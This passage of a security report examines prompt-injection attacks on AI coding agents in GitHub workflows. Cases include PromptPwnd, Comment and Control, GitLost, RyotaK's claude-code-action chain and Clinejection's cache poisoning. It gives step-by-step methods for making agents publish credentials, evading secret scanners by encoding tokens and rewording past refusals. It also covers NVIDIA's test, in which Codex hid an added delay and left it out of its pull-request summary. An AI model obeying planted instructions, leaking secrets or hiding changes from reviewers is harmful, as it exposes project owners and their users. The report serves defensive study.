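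Private material can also leave through GitHub without an attacker. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports a leak that affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. The agents posted the images to public repositories, where uploads from a coding agent look normal.

Researchers demonstrated the three attacks below in test settings, whereas the theft of publishing tokens from the Cline project in February 2026 was a real attack. Two of the demonstrations come from Aikido and Noma, which sell security products and benefit when a flaw seems widespread, so their descriptions of how the attacks work are more useful than their claims about how many projects are at risk.

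### PromptPwnd and the four permitted commands

Google develops the Gemini CLI in a public repository and used the agent to sort new issues there. In December 2025, Aikido published an attack on this workflow. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* lists three credentials that the agent held: the key for the Gemini model, an access token for Google Cloud, and a repository token that could read and change issues and pull requests.

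Google had restricted the agent's tools. It allowed only four shell commands:

- print a piece of text
- view an issue
- comment on an issue
- edit an issue

None of them opens a file or contacts a server of the attacker's choice, and the list looks reasonable for an agent that handles issues. Daelman's attack needed only the last command:

1. He submitted an issue that complained about a broken login button. Below the complaint he added a block of text made to look like extra guidance from the project's GEMINI.md file.
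2. The workflow put the issue's title and body into Gemini's prompt.
3. The planted text told Gemini to replace the issue's body, after finishing part of its normal task, with the contents of two environment variables. It gave their names.
4. Gemini ran the edit command, and the model key and repository token appeared in the body of the issue.

The restriction limited which commands Gemini could run but not what it could write in them. The edit command has to accept new text for the issue, and the planted instruction put the names of the two variables in that text. The shell would then have replaced the names with their values, and the command would have sent the result to GitHub, so one permitted command was enough to both read and publish the secrets. The comment command could probably have done the same, since it also accepts text. Daelman says the same method could have exposed the Google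 Cloud token.

He ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials, so he never had a valid Google token. Google fixed the workflow within four days of his report. The test shows that Google's published configuration was exploitable, but it doesn't show that anyone stole Google's keys. Isbarov and colleagues later tested a version of the Gemini CLI that kept the model key out of the commands' environment, so naming the variable would no longer have been enough to get it.

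Daelman also writes that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, without naming them. He adds that only some of the workflows Aikido examined were confirmed to be exploitable, and that some attacks required a collaborator's permissions.

By default, Anthropic's action runs only for people with write access to the repository. Daelman warns that if an owner lets everyone trigger it, an attacker can "almost always" leak a privileged repository token. That is hard to reconcile with GitInject, where three Claude models resisted every theft attempt that arrived in the text of an issue or pull request. Daelman does not say which models he tested or how many attempts he made, and he may have revised his payloads until one worked, whereas the GitInject tests used fixed ones. It is safest to assume that the open setting is dangerous, but Daelman published no success rate to support "almost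 always."

A hijacked agent in OpenAI's Codex action can get secrets out only if the repository owner has made two mistakes, letting users without write access run the action and turning off a default that removes the agent's administrator rights on the runner.

### Comment and Control on three vendors' agents

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan described thefts of credentials from agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. He had worked on the Google and GitHub attacks with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. He called the method "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers that attackers usually use to direct hijacked machines. Attackers don't need such a server here, because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen credentials. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his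 account.

The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. It inserted the pull request's title directly into Claude's prompt. It also did not limit Claude's tools, and it passed all of its environment variables to the commands Claude ran. Guan opened a pull request in a demonstration repository with a title that told Claude to list the runner's programs along with their environment variables. Claude reported the output as a security finding, and the workflow posted it in a comment, which exposed an Anthropic API key and the repository token.

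The output also appeared in the job's log, which Guan considers the stealthier channel because few people read logs. GitHub should redact a key that appears there unaltered, so an attacker relying on the log would normally have to disguise the key.

Four months after PromptPwnd, an attack on Google's Gemini CLI Action again led the agent to publish its own API key, which it eventually posted as a public comment on the issue it had been asked to handle. The attack began with an issue title and continued with comments that pressed the agent further.

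| Agent | Where the planted text was | How the credentials came out | Vendor's assessment | Vendor's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Comment and job log | Critical, 9.4 out of 10 | Blocked one command and expanded the security documentation | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Comment | Accepted the report | Added warnings to the system prompt | $1,337 |
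| GitHub Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue | Commit in a pull request | Known architectural limitation | Said it was exploring further restrictions | $500 |

Anthropic's score uses CVSS, the standard ten-point scale for the severity of software flaws. It measures how severe an attack is when the conditions for it exist, not how many projects meet those conditions. Pull requests from forks normally get no secrets, so an outsider can use the attack on Claude mainly where the owner has chosen a trigger that supplies them. This limit doesn't apply to the Gemini attack, because workflows that start from issues can use the repository's secrets.

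Anthropic told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Its fix blocked the command that lists running programs. Guan objects that other commands can reach the same information, and says owners should allow only the few tools a reviewer needs. He thinks the attack still works with a different payload. That is plausible given the tool's broad permissions, but SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that he didn't attempt a full bypass of the fix. Google left Gemini's tools unchanged and relies on the model to follow new warnings.

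None of the three vendors published a security advisory or listed the flaw in the public CVE catalogue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Owners who had set their workflows to use an older version of a tool therefore got no official notice to update it.

### Copilot's three runtime protections

The Copilot attack required more effort. Copilot's agent starts work when someone assigns it an issue, then opens a pull request with its work. Guan wrote an issue with a harmless request and put the real instructions in an HTML comment. A maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot but would have seen only the harmless request.

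GitHub had given the agent three protections that don't depend on the model's judgement. One removed sensitive variables from the commands the agent ran. Another scanned the agent's changes for secrets before they left the runner, and the third was a filter that limited its outbound connections.

Each protection had a gap. The agent's commands no longer contained the variables, but the programs that had launched those commands still did, as in the attack on Gemini's parent process. The scanner looked for the prefixes of GitHub's tokens, so Guan had the agent encode the tokens so that they no longer matched. The filter had to allow connections to GitHub, and the agent sent the data there in an ordinary commit. The pull request then contained a file with four credentials, which anyone able to read the repository could download and decode.

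GitHub first closed the report, saying that it knew of the issue and couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that its designers had intended to keep these credentials away from the agent's commands. GitHub then reopened the report, paid the bounty and described the exposure as a known consequence of the system's design.

Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* notes that GitHub's roadmap includes more narrowly scoped secrets and an outbound firewall for workflows in general. Narrower scoping would leave fewer credentials on the runner for an agent to find. A firewall that allows traffic to GitHub would not have stopped this attack, since Copilot already had one.

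### GitLost and the contents of a private repository

An attacker may want something other than a key. In July 2026, Noma published an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets teams describe an automated job in ordinary language and have Claude or Copilot carry it out. In *GitLost*, Levi tested a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent then read the issue's title and body and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

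Levi wrote an issue that looked like a message from a sales executive after a customer meeting. Its requests included a question about a private repository's README, the document that introduces a project. An automated step assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the READMEs of one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment.

GitHub had safeguards against this, but Levi got past them by trying different wordings. He found that adding "Additionally" led the model to rephrase its answer instead of refusing. He doesn't say how many variations he tried, so the evidence for the word's effect is anecdotal and limited to one setup.

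Levi describes the attacker as needing no credentials. The attacker does need an ordinary GitHub account to open an issue, but no access to the organisation. The attack in GitLost also depended on a risky choice by the organisation, which had already given the agent permission to read other repositories. The repository token covers only one repository, so an agent that reads others needs another credential. GitHub warns that some types of personal access token give access to every repository their owner can reach in an organisation.

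SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the test exposed only one private README, along with one from a public repository. A third repository had no README to copy. The same permissions could expose source code or internal plans. An owner can revoke and replace a stolen key, but can't make a published document private again. A secret scanner wouldn't have flagged the README unless it contained a credential.

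Noma informed GitHub before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. When The Next Web's *'GitLost'* appeared, GitHub hadn't added the note, and no code fix was available. A team that uses such a workflow therefore has to decide whether an agent that answers strangers in public should be able to read its private repositories.

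## What can a hijacked agent change in a repository?

A hijacked agent can change whatever its credentials allow, from the label on one issue to the code that every user of a project installs. GitHub controls these changes through separate permissions. The table orders the possible changes by how far their effects spread.

| Edit | Permission it needs | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text and labels | Write access to issues | People, agents and scripts that read the issue |
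| Approval of a pull request | Write access to pull requests, plus a setting that lets workflows approve | One proposed change |
| Commit on a side branch | Write access to contents | Anyone who uses the branch, and workflows that start when it changes |
| Merge into the main branch | Write access to contents, plus whatever the branch's rules require | Everyone who builds the project's current code |
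| Workflow file | Write access to contents, plus a separate permission for workflow files | Every later run of the workflow |
| Instruction file | Write access to contents | Every later agent session that loads the file |
| Tag or release | Write access to contents | Everyone who installs that version, including other projects' pipelines |

Write access to contents lets an agent move tags and publish releases, even if the owner granted it only so that the agent could fix typos on a side branch. The ordinary repository token can't change workflow files. An agent needs a stronger credential for that, such as a personal access token or the token of a GitHub App (an account for a program, which owners install on their repositories). Instruction files don't have this protection, so write access to contents is enough to change them.

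Tags come last in the table because changing them can affect projects outside the repository. The Hacker News' *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials* (2026) describes an attack on issues-helper, a component that other projects use in their workflows. The attackers moved every existing tag to a malicious commit outside the project's normal history. Projects that requested the component by version ran the attackers' code the next time their workflows started, with no pull request to review. Only projects that had specified a known-good commit by its full identifier were unaffected. The article gives no indication that a hijacked agent was involved, but an agent with write access to the repository's contents could move a tag in the same way.

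Write access also lets an intruder destroy evidence. Wiz's *Code to Cloud Attacks* notes that an attacker who steals a personal access token with write permissions can delete workflow logs, runs, pull requests and branches.

### Why workflow and instruction files matter most

A hijack normally ends when the job ends. The repository token expires, GitHub discards the runner, and the next run starts a new conversation. An attacker who gets the agent to edit a workflow or instruction file can extend the hijack to later runs.

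A changed workflow runs whenever its trigger event occurs, and each time GitHub gives it a new token and the secrets it refers to. The attacker no longer needs a model to follow injected instructions. Flawed application code also stays in the repository, but it usually runs with the application's access, not the pipeline's credentials.

Planted workflows can survive for a long time because owners don't notice them. In the GhostAction campaign, attackers use stolen developer credentials to plant workflows that steal secrets. According to ENTER.CO's *Hackers robaron accesos de GitHub y apuntaron a claves de OpenAI*, citing figures from the security company GitGuardian, the attackers returned in 2026 and reused 92 workflows they had planted in September 2025. They only had to change the address that received the secrets. By 5 October, owners had cleaned up 124 of the 772 affected repositories.

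An instruction file is less reliable for the attacker because a model has to follow it, and two of the models in GitInject refused. But it needs a weaker permission and looks like documentation. It can also undermine a defence in Anthropic's action, which replaces an outsider's copy of CLAUDE.md with the owner's copy before Claude starts. If a hijacked agent has already changed the file on the owner's main branch, the action copies in the attacker's text.

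Settings files for coding agents can be even more dangerous, because some make the harness start a program without involving the model. The Miasma worm used such files in June 2026. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) reports that an attacker used a compromised contributor account to add them to a Microsoft Azure repository. The files ran a program that collected credentials when a developer opened the project in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* adds that the attacker backdated the Azure commit to 2020 and hid it in a dormant branch. The attacker used a stolen token, not a hijacked agent, but the files would work just as well if a hijacked agent had written them.

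### RyotaK's chain from a public issue to Anthropic's action

RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, describes how an outsider could go from opening an issue to controlling a repository's code. RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, found the flaw in Anthropic's claude-code-action in January 2026 and published it in June. By default, the action was supposed to run only for people with write access. The attack went as follows:

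1. The attacker creates a GitHub App and installs it on their own repository. GitHub lets any app open issues in any public repository.
2. The attacker uses the app to open an issue in the target repository. The action's permission check accepts every app, whatever its actual permissions.
3. Claude fetches the issue. The text resembles an error message saying that the read failed and that Claude should try again using certain commands, which Claude runs.
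4. The commands only display files, so Claude Code allows them without approval. They display a system file that contains the environment variables of a running program.
5. Claude copies the variables into the issue, using an editing tool that the workflow permits.
6. The variables include credentials for OpenID Connect (OIDC), a system that lets a workflow prove its identity to outside services. The attacker uses them to get a signed identity token from GitHub and exchanges it at Anthropic's server for a token belonging to the Claude GitHub App.
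7. The new token can write to code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. The attacker uses it to push a commit.

Anthropic ran a similar workflow in the action's own repository. An attacker who pushed malicious code there could have reached the projects that use the action. RyotaK shows a test commit made through the flaw, which is good evidence that the attack chain gives write access. He presents the push to Anthropic's repository as an attack scenario. His claim that every project using the action would have been compromised goes too far, because a project that specifies an exact commit would have kept running the old code.

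RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. The action had two modes, one for requests that mention Claude and one for automatic jobs. Only the first checked that a human had started it, so Anthropic added the check to the second. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic hardened the action further through the spring and that version 1.0.94 contains all the fixes. Anthropic rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 for severity and paid RyotaK $4,800 in total.

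RyotaK also found a route that relied on permission to edit issues and didn't need a GitHub App. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues let anyone start Claude and gave it a token that could write to issues. An attacker could trick Claude into including this token in the run's summary, which anyone could read. The attacker would then wait for a maintainer to mention Claude in an issue, and use the token to rewrite that issue before Claude fetched it. The mention would start a second workflow on the maintainer's authority, but Claude would read the attacker's text and could leak the same OIDC credentials as before.

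The timing is difficult because a repository token expires when its job ends, so the maintainer would have to mention Claude while the sorting job was still running. RyotaK doesn't explain how an attacker would arrange this. Even so, owners who think issue editing is harmless have to consider which other agents will read the edited text.

Anthropic has turned off the action's public summary by default and removed secrets from the environment of the commands Claude launches. The action also now ignores issues and comments that someone edits after the workflow starts. This kind of check is hard to get right. CodeAnt AI, a code-review company, describes another flaw in the action that let a collaborator without write access change what Claude read after a maintainer had authorised the run, in which Claude could edit, commit and push. RyotaK has reported about 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's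 permission system and advises owners not to let strangers start the action, even with limited permissions.

### NVIDIA's hidden five-minute delay

An attacker can also get an instruction file into a project through a dependency. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's AI Red Team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses. The team disclosed the test to OpenAI in July 2025. It wrote a small program that printed "Hello, World!" using a library it had made malicious. It then asked Codex, which was running in an isolated environment without internet access, to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI".

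When the library ran, it checked for an environment variable that identifies a Codex machine. If it found the variable, it wrote an AGENTS.md file with orders for the agent to ignore the user's request and add a five-minute delay to the start of the program. The file also contained orders to leave the delay out of the pull request's description and describe the user's original request instead. Codex added the delay and, in a code comment, asked AI summarisers not to mention it. The pull-request summary did not mention the delay.

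Someone who read the code would probably notice the concealed delay. In the changed program that NVIDIA published, the delay has its own line, directly below a comment containing a request for secrecy, and the greeting is still "Hello, World!". A reviewer who relied on the summary would have no reason to compare it with the changed lines and so find out that Codex hadn't done what the user asked.

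OpenAI concluded in August 2025 that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond what an attacker can already do with a compromised dependency and existing AI services, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment but argues that agents add a new kind of risk, because a compromised dependency can now redirect the agent as well as run its own code.

OpenAI is right about this payload. The library runs inside the finished program, so it could have paused for five minutes without involving Codex. It might also have edited the source file itself. NVIDIA doesn't report a comparison with a library that edits the file directly, and it gives no success rate, so the test can't show how much the hijack added.

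NVIDIA's argument is stronger for other payloads. A malicious library can do only what its author wrote in advance, whereas an agent can adapt a change to code the attacker has never seen. OpenAI's mention of AI services presumably means the library could call a model itself, but that would be difficult without internet access. The agent's change also goes into the project's own code, so it remains after the owner removes the library. It arrives in a pull request with a plausible description, from an agent the owner trusts.

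OpenAI's reply also applies only when the attacker can already run code. In GitInject, an AGENTS.md file in an outsider's pull request hijacked some Codex workflows without a compromised dependency. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, researchers later demonstrated persistent prompt injection through a writable AGENTS.md in Codex workflows, and OpenAI responded by hardening its repository workflows and documenting the file as an untrusted input.

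### The autumn 2026 campaigns used stolen credentials

Attackers edited workflows in thousands of repositories in autumn 2026. The reports on these campaigns attribute the access to stolen credentials, and none describes a hijacked agent.

The new GhostAction wave peaked on 8 and 9 October. ENTER.CO reports that the attackers used about 1,900 accounts to plant workflows in more than 30,000 repositories. They tried to take 3,174 secrets, but nobody knows how many they got. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* describes a workflow that was disguised as a security audit and also searched each project's complete history for keys that developers had deleted. It appeared even in projects inactive for a decade, which suggests that the attackers' software worked through every repository the accounts could edit.

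Gheist, another campaign from the same period, put its workflow on new branches. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, found more than 13,500 of these branches from over 850 accounts. The workflow printed secrets into the log, encoded in a way GitHub's filter missed. The attacker downloaded the log and deleted the run seconds later. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that Wiz traced the tokens to password-stealing malware and earlier supply-chain attacks. *Two GitHub Campaigns, One Weak Point* (Smith, 2026) names a third October campaign, Testmetest, and also attributes it to stolen developer credentials.

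A larger campaign, wfx-loot, followed on 10 November. The attackers first opened a harmless pull request to check whether a stolen token could write to a repository. They opened more than 61,000 of these, which explains some of the large figures in the press. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), a Russian report based on Aikido's research, counts 8,093 repositories that received malicious commits. In 7,309 of them, the attackers changed an existing workflow instead of adding a new one. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reports about 1,970 confirmed public cases in which the malicious workflow ran and exposed credentials.

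Some wfx-loot commits appeared under the name of one of the WebdriverIO project's bots, and a Miasma commit listed "github-actions" as its author. A bot's name on a commit is poor evidence of a hijacked agent, because an attacker can steal the bot's token or enter the bot's name as the author.

Confirmed hijacks outside test settings are much rarer. RyotaK notes that an attacker exploited a similar misconfiguration in Cline's workflow in February 2026. The bot in Microsoft's documentation case also followed an attacker's text, but there is no evidence that its change reached users. The takeover of Trivy, a security scanner, led to malicious changes on the main branch, but the attacker used their own AI agent rather than a hijacked one.

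These campaigns show what attackers do once they can edit workflows, but they aren't evidence that hijacking an agent is a common way to get that access. Attackers who already hold thousands of working tokens have little need for prompt injection, although that could change if owners and GitHub make stolen tokens harder to use.

### What branch protection and required review stop

Branch protection lets an owner set rules for a branch, usually the main one, that can block direct changes, require an approving review before a merge, and require certain tests to pass. Under these rules, an agent with write access to contents can still propose a malicious change, but it can't put it on the main branch by itself. The rules would have stopped many of the simplest edits. GhostAction's workflow was on the main branch of the affected projects that the security company Socket examined. VPNCentral's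 *Attackers Abuse Trusted Developer Tools to Steal Source Code and Secrets* reports that a campaign called Megalodon put malicious workflows into 5,561 public repositories in May 2026 by targeting weak branch protection.

Rules for the main branch don't cover the rest of the repository. Gheist could start its workflow by pushing a new branch, so it didn't need a merge. In public repositories, GitHub required a collaborator's approval for every Gheist run that Wiz examined, and none of them executed. Help Net Security reports that this requirement doesn't apply to private repositories, where the workflows ran. Tags need their own rules, and issue text has no equivalent protection.

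Attackers can also fake the test results that branch protection rules rely on. GitHub records the result of each required test as a status check, and a program with the right permission can report one. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), the wfx-loot software forged passing checks to get past branch protection.

Required review depends on the reviewer being independent of the author. Two agents may not be independent, even if they use different models, because both may load the same instruction file. An attacker who controls that file can tell one agent to add a flaw and the other to ignore it. In GitInject, a planted instruction file made a reviewing agent pass over a security flaw that it otherwise caught.

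GitHub doesn't let workflows approve pull requests unless the owner allows it, so in many projects a person still has to give the final approval. That person may rely on an agent's summary, especially when agents produce more code than anyone has time to read. The pull request then meets the approval requirement even though nobody has examined the changed lines.

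## How does control of one workflow lead to the next system?

An attacker who controls one workflow can often reach others through what the workflows share. The controlled workflow may save files that another one loads, hold a token that works outside its own job, or build a package that thousands of other machines install. An attacker can therefore use an agent with few permissions to reach systems that the agent itself has no permission to access.

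The best-documented example is Clinejection, a chain of weaknesses that the security researcher Adnan Khan found in the Cline project. An attacker could use the title of an issue to reach the tokens Cline used to publish its software, even though Cline had never given those tokens to the agent that read the issue.

### Storage that workflows share

Steps in the same job share a workspace, so if a build step follows the agent's step, anything the agent changed goes into the build. Jobs are better separated, because GitHub's own runners start each one on a clean machine. A self-hosted runner may keep its disk between jobs, and an attacker can leave files there for the next one. Jobs can also pass each other artifacts, which are files that one job saves for later use.

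Downloading a project's dependencies takes time, so a workflow can save them in a cache for later runs to restore. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, runs share caches by branch or tag, even if they belong to different workflows. A workflow that sorts issues and one that publishes releases both normally run on the default branch, so they use the same cache. In cache poisoning, an attacker uses the issue-sorting workflow to save malicious files that the release workflow will load.

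In *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, Khan (2024) explained why a read-only repository token doesn't prevent this. GitHub gives every job a separate runtime token for the cache, even if the job never uses caching. The permissions an owner set for the repository token had no effect on the cache token. Until then, many developers, Khan included, had thought it safe to run an outsider's code on the default branch as long as the job had a read-only token and no secrets.

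An attacker with the runtime token could also choose a cache entry's key, which workflows use to find the entry and often compute from the project's list of dependencies. The runner computed the key and GitHub's server didn't check it, so the attacker could store malicious files under the key that a release workflow would request. The restore step then unpacked the whole archive without checking that it contained only the expected folders, so an entry that should hold dependencies could overwrite the project's build instructions.

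Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, and deleting one takes a permission that a restricted job lacks. But GitHub by default limits each repository's cache to 10 GB and removes the least recently used entries when it is full. An attacker can therefore fill the cache with junk to push out the genuine entries, then save malicious ones under the same keys. GitHub used to clear the excess about once a day, so attackers often had to break in more than once. On 20 November 2025 it began clearing the excess immediately, which let attackers do all of this in a single run.

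### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

Cline added its issue-sorting workflow a month later, on 21 December. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 with a shell, file-editing tools and web access. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the workflow copied the issue's title into the prompt. The attack on it has six steps:

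1. The attacker opens an issue. Its title resembles an error message and asks the agent to install a helper package before it continues with the issue.
2. Claude installs the package. The address names Cline's own repository, but it points to a commit in the attacker's fork, which GitHub also serves under the original project's address.
3. The package contains a script that runs automatically before installation. Claude has no chance to inspect it.
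4. The script takes the job's cache token, fills the cache with junk and saves malicious files under the keys that the nightly release workflow uses.
5. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly workflow starts on schedule and restores those files as its dependencies. The attacker's code now runs in a job that can publish software.
6. The code sends the attacker the tokens for the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, which distribute extensions for code editors, and for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages.

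Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, using his own API key. Claude ran the payload in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. It was the most resistant model in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Claude had little reason to object to the title, because installing a package is routine and the harmful part was in a script it never read. From the third step onwards, the attack doesn't need the model.

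The attack didn't require the issue-sorting and nightly workflows to use the same cache key, though Willison (2026) writes in his note on *Clinejection* that they did. Any job with write access to the cache could save an entry under any key, so Cline couldn't have prevented the attack by turning off caching in the issue-sorting workflow.

### Why a nightly token equalled a production token

Cline published nightly releases, which were automatic builds of the latest code for people willing to test it, and production releases for everyone else. The nightly workflow had its own secrets, which suggests that a thief who stole them could have damaged only the nightly releases.

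The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published the nightly and production versions of its extension under one identity. A token from the nightly workflow could therefore publish the production extension too. npm can limit a token to a single package, but Cline released the nightly and production versions of its command-line program as the same package, so a token with that limit could still publish both.

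Cline told Khan that its production release workflow required a maintainer's approval. That workflow also didn't load anything from the cache. Someone with a nightly token could bypass both precautions by uploading a release directly to the registry, without starting any of Cline's workflows.

### Why a restricted first token did not contain the attack

Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) says that Cline had limited the issue-sorting job's repository token so that it could read the repository and edit issues but couldn't push code. The only other secret in the job was the key for Anthropic's model. The job would have looked fairly harmless from a list of its permissions.

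The diagram shows the wider system. Each arrow leads from something an attacker controls to something the attacker can then control or change.

```
Any GitHub user
    |
    |  issue title
    v
Issue-sorting workflow
    |-- repository token (reads code, edits issues)
    |-- Anthropic API key
    |
    |  cache token
    v
Cache of the default branch
    |
    |  restored dependencies
    v
Nightly release workflows
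    |-- VS Code Marketplace token --> production extension
    |-- OpenVSX token --------------> production extension
    |-- npm token ------------------> production CLI package

|

|  installation

v
                                      Users' computers
```

Cline could have removed the repository token without closing the path from the issue title to users' computers, because that path runs through the cache token. To judge what an outsider can reach, an owner has to follow every arrow in this graph from the starting point, including those that begin in another workflow.

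Removing any one arrow on the main path would have blocked this attack. For example, the agent could have run without a shell, or the nightly workflow could have downloaded fresh dependencies. Separate publisher identities and package names for nightly releases would have left the path open but kept the thief away from the production versions.

GitHub has since stopped workflows on the default branch from writing to that branch's cache if an outsider can trigger them, a change announced in June in *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). This should cover workflows that start from new issues. Workflows that start on a schedule or when someone pushes code can still write to the cache, so an attacker could still poison it by hijacking an agent in one of those workflows through a web page or a dependency.

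### The clock

The times below are in UTC and come from Khan, from Rizwan and from Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation based largely on public records of GitHub activity.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw to Cline privately |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan sends three more messages and gets no substantive reply |
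| 28 January, 03:39 | An unknown account forks Cline's repository |
| 28 January, 03:51 | The account opens an issue with an injection in its title |
| 28 January, 03:56 | The account closes the issue and renames it "user error" |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; within about 30 minutes Cline removes the workflow and starts to replace its tokens, but it deletes the wrong npm token |
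| 10 February | An anonymous emailer tells Khan that they hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials; Khan alerts Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing token |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm |
| 17 February, 19:23 to 19:30 | Cline publishes a clean version and marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid |

The fork and the malicious issue were twelve minutes apart. If the attack then followed Khan's route, the attacker had to wait for Cline's nightly job, which ran at about 2 a.m., and could not have stolen the tokens until some 22 hours after the issue appeared. Bargury dates the credential compromise to when the issue was opened, which is too early if the attack depended on the nightly job.

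Any GitHub user could exploit the flaw for 50 days, and Cline had Khan's report for 39 of them. Removing the workflow didn't invalidate a token that someone had already copied. Rizwan explains that Cline checked its work on npm's token page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens. The exposed token wasn't listed there and worked for eight more days, even though the anonymous email had given Cline reason to look again.

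### What Cline confirmed and what others infer

Cline confirms both ends of the chain. Rizwan says that any GitHub user could have used the agent to run code, that the job shared a cache with the nightly workflow, and that an unauthorised party published version 2.3.0 with a compromised npm token. He describes the steps in between as things an attacker "could" do, without saying that this attacker did them. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen.

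Khan's evidence concerns the middle of the chain. He built Cacheract, a demonstration tool that poisons caches and hides in the clean-up step that follows a checkout. If Cacheract doesn't fit the runner properly, that step fails without printing anything, which almost never happens otherwise. Khan found such failures in Cline's nightly jobs and concluded that someone had probably poisoned the cache, possibly with his tool. He considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but said the original entry point was unclear.

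The malicious issue no longer exists on GitHub, but Bargury recovered its title from GH Archive, a public log of activity on the site. The attacker had used the title to ask Claude to install a helper package from a commit in the attacker's fork. The package's script downloaded and ran a second script, which Bargury couldn't recover. There is therefore good evidence of the attacker's instructions to the agent, but no public record of what happened on the runner afterwards.

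He also thinks the attacker copied the method from Khan. Khan had tested his injections in a copy of the repository that was public at the time, and the attacker's title closely resembled those tests. This would explain how someone used the technique almost two weeks before Khan published it.

Bargury is highly confident that the person behind the issue also published the npm release, but the evidence for that is weaker. The two events were 20 days apart, nobody has published anything that directly connects them, and anyone could have exploited the vulnerability for weeks. Still, the malicious issue, the failed nightly jobs and the use of the npm token occurred in the order that Khan's chain predicts. That chain is the most likely explanation, and the alternatives require a second, unknown leak of the same token.

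### A harmless package in an unauthorised release

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and one added line, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline found that its own program file was identical to the previous version's. The editor extensions were unaffected.

Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), gives the release a severity rating of "low", while a second entry, OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), lists it as "Malicious code in cline". Whoever held the token chose to run a harmless command, so the low rating fits the harm that users suffered. But it understates the seriousness of the breach, because they could have run any command on the computer of anyone who installed the package.

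Bargury believes the attacker was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw. The same account had attacked a New Relic test repository a day earlier, and he says the software company had set it up for such attempts. The choice of payload supports his reading but can't establish a motive.

Cline hasn't said how many people installed the release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes the security company Socket, which put the package's downloads at around 90,000 a week. At an even rate, that would be roughly 4,300 in the eight hours 2.3.0 was live, though some of those would be automated downloads or requests for older versions. The same record shows that StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, detected the release at 11:40, 14 minutes after it appeared, and that Cline took almost eight hours to replace it.

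### A bot's token in the Angular project

Sometimes an attacker needs more than the first stolen token to reach the next system. Khan's *Turning Almost Nothing into a Supply Chain Compromise of Angular* describes such a case from December 2025, which did not involve an AI agent. One of the supporting repositories for Angular, Google's framework for building web applications, had a test workflow that only printed information about itself. The workflow had a read-only token and no secrets, but an outsider could run code in it through a specially named branch.

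Khan poisoned the repository's cache from this workflow. The next day, a scheduled job that updates dependencies loaded the poisoned files and sent him the access token of angular-robot, a bot account. The token could change labels in the main Angular repository but couldn't write code there, so its formal permissions gave him very little.

He then found that the bot regularly proposed updates from its own fork, which anyone with the stolen token could edit. Angular's automation normally cancels a maintainer's approval if the contributor changes the pull request afterward, but it made an exception for this bot. An attacker could wait for an approval, replace the update with a malicious one, and let a maintainer merge it. The malicious code would then run in Angular's pipeline, where it could steal a key with administrative rights over the main repository.

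Khan carried out only the first three of his ten steps, up to the theft of the bot's token. He inferred the remaining steps from Angular's published workflows and settings, because testing them would have meant putting malicious code into the main branch. Google accepted his argument, classed the flaw as a supply-chain compromise and paid him $31,337. The case is strong evidence for the cache attack and reasonable evidence for what could have followed, although a maintainer might have noticed the replaced update before merging it.

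### Cloud roles that trust a pipeline

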